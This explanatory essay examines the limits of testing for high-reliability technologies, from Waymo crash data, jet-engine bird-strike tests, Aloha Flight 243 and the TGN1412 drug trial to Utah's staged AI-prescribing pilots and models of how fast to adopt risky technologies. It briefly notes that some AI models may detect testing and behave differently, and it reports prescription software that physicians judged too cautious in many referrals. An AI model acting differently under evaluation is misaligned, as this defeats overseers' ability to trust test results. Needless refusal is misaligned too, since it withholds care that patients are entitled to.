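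The company did this analysis itself, but with crash reports that outsiders can check. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving driverless cars but not the miles driven, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute also concludes that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The company's analysis leaves out freeways, cannot adjust for time of day, and omits a crash from the serious category if Waymo could not obtain the police report in time. These gaps could shift the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain differences this large. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

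Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just have met the conventional standard of proof. A single death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and rural highways.

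It is not obvious what should count as a failure. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Few people would blame the Waymo, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths in which the driver did nothing wrong, so leaving such deaths out of Waymo's rate alone would bias the comparison.

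With so few events, one decision of this kind can change a conclusion. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one crash accounts for a third of Waymo's rate. In that crash, a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit a line of stopped cars and pushed one of them into a Waymo. Without it, the ratio would fall to about 1.

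The figures for less severe crashes do provide some evidence about deaths. The serious category includes fatal crashes, so no more than about three of those counted can have been fatal. Waymo's cars also avoid speeding and drunk driving, which are leading causes of road deaths. But inferring a lower death rate from a lower injury rate assumes that a machine's crashes have the same mix of severity as people's. A software fault might cause very few minor crashes and one terrible one. Waymo also changes its software over time, so the 271 million miles combine many versions, and the newest has a much shorter record.

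Zipper (2026) took the sceptical view in January in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The title's claim is still accurate for deaths, but it is hard to defend for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo operates.

### Letting computers run the tests

Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Simulated miles cost little, so a developer could in principle drive billions of them before release.

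Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered this possibility in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their argument twenty years later. They still thought that some requirements went beyond what anyone could demonstrate before use, and noted that some had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant. But they rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, of a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, for all software, because a protection system of a few lines of code is too different from a national air traffic network.

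Fast, cheap computers now let engineers run enormous numbers of tests on an emulator, a program that imitates the real machine. At 1,000 simulated demands per second, the three billion needed for the new reactor would take about 35 days. Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous situations can find rare failures in fewer runs.

Engineers also have to trust the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. If the harness never produces a certain combination of sensor readings, the successful runs provide no evidence about how the program handles it. If the programmers and the people who built the oracle worked from the same mistaken specification, the oracle will accept the program's mistake as a correct answer. If engineers see a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a shared mistake, another three billion runs would not reduce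 it, because the oracle would accept the same wrong answer every time.

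## Why can a technology pass its tests and still fail in use?

By repeating a test, engineers learn only how the technology behaves under that test's conditions. The result applies to real use only if those conditions match real use in every way that affects the outcome. Engineers can check for the differences they think of, but they cannot check whether they have missed any.

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators judge dangerous technologies, explains that the number of factors that might matter is potentially infinite, while testers can control only a few. They have to leave most of them out, relying on what they already believe about which ones matter. They could run a second test to check one of those beliefs, but that test would leave factors out too.

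Trevor Pinch, another sociologist, argued in 1993 that people who apply a test result to real use are judging that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. Other competent people may disagree. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) quotes Pinch as saying that tests get engineers "closer to the real world" but "not all the way".

According to Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who tested American nuclear missiles were privately sceptical about predicting a missile's performance in war from its test flights, because they knew how many assumptions the tests contained. MacKenzie also observed that outsiders tend to trust a technology more than the people who produce the evidence about it, so a general who reads a test report may be more confident in the missile than the engineers who wrote the report.

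An ordinary laboratory precaution, such as using sterile soil, can hide a danger. In the 1990s, a German company modified a common soil bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol and a sludge that farmers could use as fertiliser. Early safety tests reportedly used sterile soil, which contained no other microbes for the bacterium to disturb. When researchers in Oregon added sludge containing the live bacteria to soil in which wheat was growing, the plants died within two weeks. One of the researchers, Elaine Ingham, later told a New Zealand inquiry that American regulators had approved field trials and that the bacterium could have spread around the world. She withdrew the claim about formal approval and conceded that her wider fear went beyond what had been directly observed. The Oregon experiment did not show how the bacterium would have fared in open fields.

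### Firing birds at a jet engine

The test of whether an aircraft engine can cope with birds involves many judgements of similarity. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the version that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required at the time. Engineers fixed a new engine to an outdoor stand and ran it at its maximum climbing speed, with the fan blade tips moving at close to the speed of sound. A compressed-air cannon then fired dead birds into it at 200 knots (about 230 miles an hour).

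| Birds fired | The engine fails the test if |
|---|---|
| One of 4 pounds (8 pounds for very large engines) | it breaks up, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its casing, or will not shut down |
| Eight of 1.5 pounds, in quick succession | any of these happens, it loses more than 25% of its power, or it stops within five minutes |
| Sixteen of 3 ounces, in quick succession | the same conditions apply as for the eight birds |

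Engineers then had to interpret the result. If an engine failed because two birds had hit the same blade, the FAA could call the strike unrepresentative and allow another attempt. An engine that kept running might have to be tested again if the birds had missed the intended points.

The volleys stand in for flocks. The regulation, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 33.76*, requires engineers to "simulate a flock encounter" with the smallest birds. Critics doubted that birds arriving one after another resemble a flock arriving all at once. Real flocks can also be much bigger than the volleys. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach. The volleys included no large birds, although geese, swans and storks fly in flocks.

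Some critics also argued that the birds should hit the engine at 250 knots, because aircraft may fly that fast below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because speed affects how much of the bird each blade slices off. It said that 200 knots was more likely to put the greatest stress on the critical part of the blade. The pilots' association called this an unproven assumption.

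The FAA was defending a test of the worst case, which does not need to look like a typical accident. But engineers have to know what the worst case is. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 33.76-1B* (2023), recommends that manufacturers work out beforehand which kind of damage most limits the engine. For most modern airliner engines, this is stress on the front edge of the fan blades. Manufacturers have to identify that limit from what they already understand about the engine, so the test can have the same gaps as their understanding.

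On January 15, 2009, a US Airways flight hit Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost power in both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. A second engine gave less protection than multiplying the two engines' failure rates would suggest, because one flock could disable both.

The test had concentrated on the fan at the front of the engine. In *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2018), the FAA acknowledged that the test did not adequately show whether the engine's core, the inner part where fuel burns, could take in birds. The test used a high fan speed to strain the blades, but this made it easier on the core because a faster fan throws more of a bird outwards. The FAA proposed an additional test at the lowest fan speed expected when an aircraft climbs through 3,000 feet, according to Aerospace Testing International's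 *FAA proposes new engine test for bird ingestion*. It adopted a core test in April 2023. AIN's *New Bird Ingestion Test Rule for Aircraft* (2023) traces the rule to the Hudson accident 14 years earlier.

Bird-strike tests use fixed weights, speeds and aiming points so that regulators can hold every manufacturer to the same standard, though this makes the birds less like a real flock. Firing a mixed flock from random angles into a worn engine would be more realistic, but no two tests would be the same. If one engine passed and another failed, nobody could tell whether the second engine was weaker or was hit by a worse flock.

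The choice of bird is a similar compromise. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds because frozen ones may still contain ice or have dried out. But it specifies the birds' weight and not their species, so engineers can use chickens, which are cheap but rarely hit jet engines outside tests. A cormorant of the same weight may be denser and do more damage. Artificial birds would be more uniform than chickens, but even a test with a real chicken accurately represents only a collision with that particular bird.

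The test still has some value. Engines routinely take in birds with little trouble. Downer doubts that any efficient engine could withstand a flock of Canada geese, and thinks a very occasional forced landing is probably acceptable in exchange for affordable flights.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Critics of the bird-strike test could name the differences that worried them. Boeing's engineers had no such warning when they tested the 737's body for metal fatigue, the gradual weakening and cracking of metal under repeated stress.

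On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 95 people on board when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off at 24,000 feet. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, a flight attendant died and eight people were seriously injured. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

The designers had expected some cracks, because pressurising the cabin stretches an airliner's skin slightly on every flight, and over thousands of flights this wears out the metal. They believed cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. As a backup, strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that a small flap of skin would open and release the air safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

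Boeing tested these beliefs. Its engineers thought a broken engine blade would cause the largest tears, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks, but the Aloha aircraft's fuselage failed after only 89,680 flights.

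The important difference was in the glue that joined the overlapping sheets of skin on early 737s and carried the load between them. Workers had to keep it very cold until they used it, and condensation or early warming could spoil the bond. Where the glue failed, moisture got between the sheets and corroded them, which was a particular problem in Hawaii's salty air. The rivets then had to carry the load, and small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. These cracks could suddenly join into one that was too long for the tear straps to stop.

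Boeing tested a new, well-glued fuselage in a dry laboratory for two lifetimes, and no fatigue cracks appeared. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989) that the good glued joints were probably the reason. It still recommended that manufacturers test all new designs for at least two lifetimes. A test of that length can miss a problem if the sample lacks the defect that causes it, and the NTSB added that testing was no substitute for inspections throughout an aircraft's life.

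Boeing's mistaken belief that damaged skin would flap open visibly also made the cracks harder to discover. Because of it, the company left the fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft.

### Epistemic accidents

Downer calls this kind of failure an epistemic accident. It happens because an assumption about a technology turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to believe it.

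Downer contrasts epistemic accidents, which result from a false belief, with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several minor faults combine in a complex system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a blocked filter, closed valves and misleading indicator lights contributed to a meltdown. Engineers already knew that valves sometimes stick, and the same combination of faults might never occur again. An epistemic accident, by contrast, is likely to recur until somebody discovers the false belief. In the first four months of 1954, metal fatigue brought down one Comet airliner and then a second, because investigators could not work out the cause from the first crash. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, with which engineers have less experience.

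Aloha is a weak example for his further claim that such accidents are unavoidable, because there were several warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in the glued joints by 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. Aloha reported a fatigue crack in one of these joints in 1984. In October 1987, six months before the accident, another Boeing test produced cracks at several sites. At about the same time, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect some of the joints, although Boeing had recommended checking them all. The Aloha fuselage failed at a joint that the order did not cover. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but did not tell the crew.

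The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that Aloha's maintenance programme failed to detect the damage. Downer replies that warning signs look clear only in hindsight, and that his argument does not depend on this case. The FAA's account partly supports him, since it says people knew about the cracking but did not fully understand its implications. Even so, the warnings in 1987 were specific enough to justify checking every joint, and the NTSB believed doing so might have made the accident less likely. The designers' original mistake was reasonable, but by 1988 the accident was probably avoidable.

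The general argument is stronger than the example. Some accidents result from false beliefs, and even careful tests cannot guarantee that a belief is true, so some accidents will probably result from false beliefs that careful people had good reason to hold. The argument does not show how common such accidents are, and Downer accepts that many, perhaps most, failures have organisational causes.

### When the world responds

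Aloha's flights between islands were also so short that its aircraft went through pressurisation cycles at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed in its maintenance advice. But the airline scheduled its major checks by hours flown, so too many cycles passed between them. It split each check into 52 separate pieces of work, and staff knew that every aircraft had to be ready for the next day's flights. They came to regard signs of corrosion as normal.

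The FAA lists effective maintenance among the assumptions that proved false. Boeing could have found the glue problem by testing a badly bonded fuselage in salty air, but no laboratory test could have shown how an airline with a busy schedule would maintain the fuselage.

A test that was representative when engineers designed it can stop being so when conditions change. The FAA tightened its bird-strike rules in 2007 partly because of changes in bird patterns, according to AIN's *Bird ingestion test requirements amended* (2007). The American army's data on rifle reliability became less useful in Vietnam, which Downer attributes to the humidity and to changes in soldiers' discipline.

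Rivals and opponents have an incentive to find ways around a new technology, which can make its test results out of date. Once a bank introduces a new fraud check, criminals can study it and change their methods, so a test against last year's frauds may overstate how well the check works. An army can develop defences against a new missile after seeing it in action. Some AI models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently during the test.

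Institutions also respond to new technologies. If driverless cars become common, insurers may change their prices, courts may assign blame differently and cities may redesign streets, all of which could affect how people use the cars. Noortje Marres studied street trials of intelligent vehicles in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. According to Sociology Lens' *Put to the test*, Marres argues that engineers designed these trials to evaluate individual vehicles and road users, but that the trials could also test society. Pedestrians might, for example, step into the road more freely once they learn that the cars always stop.

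### Most engineering works

These doubts about testing may seem too pessimistic, since bridges generally stay up and phones generally work. Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, argued in 1990 that engineers care more about usefulness than truth, so philosophical doubts about tests rarely hinder them. The historian Edward Constant similarly observed in 1999 that "most of our stuff works most of the time."

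Downer accepts that a test can be useful without being perfectly representative in most engineering, where people can tolerate an occasional failure, but not for claims of extreme reliability. Engineers who claim that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours are claiming to be almost certain, so even a slight doubt about the test matters.

A formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety arguments shows how much a possible gap in testing adds to the expected failure rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests missed something important, in which case the product would fail once every 10,000 hours. This adds one failure per ten million hours to the expected rate. That is negligible for a phone that should fail once every 1,000 hours, but it raises the expected failure rate of a flight computer that should fail once in a billion hours to about a hundred times the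 target.

The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan shows how one mistaken belief can affect both a design and its assessment. The engineers who designed its flood defences underestimated how large an earthquake could strike off the coast, and so how large a tsunami could follow. Regulators assessed the defences using models with the same assumption, so they missed the error. Downer considers the 2011 disaster at least partly an epistemic accident, because the assumption reflected the best seismology available when the plant was built. He acknowledges that the case is weaker if operators should have updated the plant as the science changed.

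Airliners do achieve extreme reliability, but Downer attributes this mainly to long experience with similar designs, which a new kind of reactor would lack.

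## What does a staged real-world trial add?

A staged trial provides some real-world experience with a new technology while exposing only a few people to any problems the tests missed. It can also reveal failures caused by how people use a product. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews cites a study of a computer system that doctors used to order treatment. The system was meant to reduce medical errors, but it did not perform in practice as people had anticipated, and patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced.

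### The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument for learning this way in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He compared utopian engineers, who try to rebuild a society according to one plan, with piecemeal engineers, who reform one institution at a time. Both will make mistakes, because nobody can foresee every effect of a reform. The piecemeal engineer can compare the expected result with the actual one and work out what went wrong. A wholesale change alters too much at once for anyone to trace a failure to its cause, and leaders who have staked everything on the plan have reason to silence critics. Popper counted a new tax, or even the opening of a shop, as a small social experiment.

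Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, reached a similar view by looking at how officials work. In his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he argued that they cannot list every option and consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Experience with the last step helps them judge the next, and they can correct mistakes fairly quickly. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this works only if present policies are roughly satisfactory and new problems resemble old ones. That is a serious limitation for a transformative technology, which may have no close predecessor.

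In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the argument to technological risk. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers nobody foresaw. If regulators require proof that a trial is safe before allowing it, they also prevent the trials from which people learn to handle errors. And money spent guarding against a hundred imagined hazards, most of which will never occur, is not available for the hospitals, skills and general knowledge that would help in whatever disaster does happen.

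Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people understand well and can predict. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, had argued that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Staged trials are an attempt to create those conditions.

### Why experience works for airliners but not for reactors

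Downer sees a paradox in airliner safety. No test can confirm that a new model meets the one-in-a-billion target, yet the record in service has usually matched regulators' predictions that it would. He cites a 1998 calculation that a person who took one random flight a day would have to fly for 19,000 years to have a better than even chance of dying in a crash.

He argues that regulators do something easier than their official procedure suggests. They look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes in the new one will do no harm, and assume that it will be about as reliable. This works because manufacturers change so little, having refined the same basic design for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

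Engineers also learn more from accidents when designs are stable. Investigators of the Comet crashes of the 1950s, for example, found that stress fractures had formed at the corners of the rectangular windows, and Downer says this is why airliners now have rounded ones. Lessons this specific remain useful only if the next aircraft closely resembles the last.

The supersonic airliner Concorde differed from the usual design. It needed a new wing shape, special alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

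One crash is weak evidence for that. An aircraft that averaged one crash per 500,000 flights would still have had about a 10 per cent chance of a crash in 50,000. But Concorde does show how slowly evidence accumulates with a small fleet. Even if it had never crashed, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on its crash rate at about one in 17,000 flights, which is far too high for an airliner.

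Nuclear reactors have the same problem on a larger scale. The world had only about 400 working reactors in 2011. Even if they had all run since the 1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated roughly 200 million hours, far short of the three billion needed to support the airliner target. Downer thinks reactors need roughly the same level of reliability.

Reactors also vary much more than airliners. They work on several principles, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as earthquakes and floods, so a lesson from one plant may not apply to another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the designs involved had little relevance to plants elsewhere. Downer replies that the accident-free years of other plants must then have little relevance to one another too.

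He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have occurred about once in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, more often than official assessments predicted. This is compatible with Parson's view that nuclear power has killed relatively few people, since a meltdown can happen without causing many deaths. A company that built hundreds of identical small reactors could eventually collect an operating record like an airliner's, but it would have to run the first reactors without that record.

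Aviation also gained its experience by putting people at risk. Air forces accept much more risk than airlines, so military pilots in effect tested many of the innovations first. Engineers learned the rest from accidents, some of which killed passengers.

### How to build a stage

A well-designed trial is meant to provide similar lessons with less harm. It begins with limited exposure, so that a failure can hurt only a few people. The testers need a measurement that would reveal the failures they care about soon enough to act on them. They also need to decide in advance which results will halt the trial. Without such a stopping rule, people who have invested in the product may explain a bad result away. Finally, the testers need to be able to undo the change, for example by returning patients to an older treatment.

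Drug developers use this structure to test new medicines in people. The numbers below are typical for each phase. The last column applies the rule of three, assuming no serious reactions occur.

| Phase | People who take part | Main purpose | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | 15% to 3% |
| 2 | 100 to 300 patients | Look for benefits and common side effects | 3% to 1% |
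| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment | 1% to 0.1% |

Each phase of a drug trial provides the evidence for exposing more people in the next. But a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients, so regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

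### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in a phase 1 trial in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody the German company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activates the cells much more strongly than usual. TeGenero hoped it would mainly increase the number of regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system.

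Rodents and monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412, although the monkeys released low levels of cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, concludes that even this small effect should have prompted more caution. The company gave the men in the trial one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had not harmed the monkeys, which looked like a generous safety margin.

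Staff gave the drug to one volunteer after another, about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction, and by then it was too late to use the first man's reaction to protect the others. They were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, and all survived. Accounts differ on whether several organs failed in all six men or in at least four of them. Some of the injuries were permanent, and Wilkinson (2006), in *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*, reports that fingers and toes had to be amputated.

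In the men, the antibody had activated another group of T cells, effector memory cells, which triggered a massive release of cytokines. The monkeys' effector memory cells did not carry CD28, so the antibody could not activate them. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* notes that nobody knew about this difference in 2006. Researchers took six years to work out what had happened, and *Living in LALA land?* suggests that they had also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. This was an epistemic accident in Downer's sense, because the safety margin depended on a reasonable but false belief about monkeys.

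The trial limited the harm to six people, as a first stage should. But if staff had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would probably have injured only him.

An expert group led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations. For new and potentially riskier drugs, the group advised giving the first dose to only one person and then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also thought drugs that affect the immune system might be better tested first in patients with the disease than in healthy volunteers.

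European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and later updated it. Companies now estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, instead of relying only on the largest dose that was harmless in animals. A Russian company later tested the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose and raising it in steps, and reported no cytokine storm.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

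Utah is using a similar structure to test software. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. In the first (100 patients), two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second (up to 500 patients), the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the software refers to a human.

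The trial also limits which cases the software may handle and sets conditions for moving between stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the software may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and that it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. To advance to the next stage, the software must agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription.

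If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the risk. After 500 patients without one, the bound is 0.6 per cent. But two physicians check each of the first 100 prescriptions, so a clean result for those patients is evidence about the software and the physicians together. If the limit of 500 includes those patients, the software will have prescribed by itself for only 400, and the bound for the software alone would be 0.75 per cent.

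Serious reactions to acne creams are also rare, so even mediocre software would probably pass that test. Agreeing with physicians is harder, but if the software disagrees with them in 5 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 per cent. Agreement also shows only that the software prescribes as physicians would, not that patients get better. In the third stage, an error that causes no complaint has only a one in ten chance of appearing in the monthly sample.

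These gaps matter less for acne than they would for heart disease, because the harm from a wrong acne prescription is usually small and easy to reverse. The office says it is less willing to test a product if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

An earlier pilot in Utah shows why it matters how testers count cases. Software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. At first, the company could apply for lighter review once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. The office now requires 250 within each group of drugs. Under the old rule, a group with only ten prescriptions could have advanced along with the rest. Ten clean cases leave an upper bound of roughly 26 per cent on the error rate, compared with 1.2 per cent for 250 clean cases.

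Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share of all renewal recommendations that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97 per cent. The software referred the other 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those referrals.

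The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. One of its founders said the company could tune the software to approve more renewals. That would be a reasonable response to the results, but they would then apply only partly to the new version.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

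### How quickly should use expand?

A staged trial helps people decide whether to expand the use of a technology, but not how fast the whole economy should adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models that second decision. In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

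Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. A planner who wants the best outcome for society should let a sector switch when:

gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if it is, and η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back. The loss includes all future damage, discounted at a yearly rate because people value later benefits and harms less.

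Adoption should start slowly, and only in sectors where a disaster would do little damage, because μ is high at first and the new technology is barely better than the old one. As μ falls, the damage that the planner can accept rises at an increasing rate, so adoption tends to speed up over time. The acceptable damage roughly doubles when μ halves from 20 to 10 per cent, and roughly doubles again when μ halves to 5 per cent.

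In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and an expected wait of 20 years if there is to be one. Half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Their formula gives these results for two versions of the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one will come | Sectors that should have switched if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same at 3.8% a year |
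|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, society should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly. One reason is that the damage in a sector that can't switch back would also grow faster. The other is that most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. If a disaster's damage would be smaller than the technology's output, society should instead adopt the faster-improving technology more quickly.

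The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4 per cent, growth of 3.8 per cent nearly cancels the discounting, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. At 6 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 31 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one. The paradox can therefore occur but is not a general rule, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about conclusions that depend on their assumptions.

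Their argument that private firms will adopt a new technology too quickly is less surprising, because a firm receives the gains but bears only part of any damage to others. They consider a regulatory sandbox as one remedy, in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely while more dangerous ones wait. Utah's decision to begin with prescription renewals and acne creams follows a similar logic within medicine.

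In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the case where people can discover harms only through use, so that slower adoption means slower learning.

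In Gans's two-period model, the chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals the share of possible use that society has adopted. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 35 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and causes damage of 3 per period. If society could not learn about harm from early use, it should reject the technology, because the expected loss is 0.05 per period.

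Now suppose that society can adopt the technology fully, learn whether it is harmful and abandon it if so. It still expects to lose 0.05 in the first period. But there is a 65 per cent chance that the technology is harmless and will bring a benefit of 1 in the second period. If benefits in that period count for 90 per cent as much as immediate ones, the total is:

−0.05 + (0.65 × 1 × 0.9) = 0.535

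Full adoption is worthwhile if society can reverse it, even though the planner initially expected the technology to do more harm than good. If society cannot reverse adoption, full use has an expected value of about −0.095, which is worse than rejecting the technology. The best choice is then to adopt the technology at about 46 per cent of possible use in the first period, for an expected value of about 0.09. Partial adoption gives society a chance to discover the harm before committing completely.

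The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use helps people learn, it may make sense to experiment in a few sectors. Gans's (2024) newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

How small those experiments can be depends on the harm. Gans's assumption about detection is too pessimistic for a side effect that affects 1 user in 100, because a trial with a few hundred users would probably reveal it. But some harms arise only when nearly everyone uses a technology. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but has broader effects on behaviour once it is in general use. A trial with a few hundred users could miss those effects, however carefully the testers measured.

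## When is a staged trial impossible or unacceptable?

A staged trial protects people only if a small version behaves like the large one, harm appears before the next stage begins, and the testers can still stop. Some technologies don't meet all of these conditions, and others may meet them but expose people who never agreed to take part.

### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. In one widely discussed version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. In 2010 three climate scientists and a philosopher argued that testing the effect on the climate would require something close to full deployment.

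Researchers can test some parts on a small scale, for example by releasing a little gas from an aircraft and measuring the droplets over the first minutes or hours. But a working scheme would keep adding gas to air that already contained droplets. Theory predicts that those droplets would grow larger than the ones volcanoes produce and would cool the Earth less effectively. The scheme would then need more gas, and researchers could find out how much more only by creating a large, lasting cloud.

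The other difficulty is that natural variations in the weather hide a small effect, as volcanoes have shown:

| Source | Sulphur dioxide | Effect on the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Kasatochi eruption, 2008 | 1.5 million tonnes | Too small to measure |
| Sarychev eruption, 2009 | About 2 million tonnes | Too small to measure |
| Pinatubo eruption, 1991 | 20 million tonnes | About 0.5°C of cooling in 1992 and a much weaker Asian monsoon |

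A weaker test could run for longer, but the time needed rises steeply as the cooling gets smaller. If temperatures vary randomly from year to year with standard deviation s, an average over n years is uncertain by about s/√n. To measure a cooling of c degrees with a given relative precision, n must be proportional to (s/c)². Half the cooling therefore takes four times as long to measure, and a tenth takes a hundred times as long. In practice it would take even longer, because warm years tend to cluster and the oceans respond slowly.

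The 2010 critics thought a useful test would need a large effect sustained for about a decade. They considered releases of 5 million tonnes a year, equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every four years. In climate models, these releases also reduced summer rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. Restricting the releases to the Arctic would not contain the effects, since the models still showed weaker monsoons and cooling as far south as 30°N, the latitude of Cairo.

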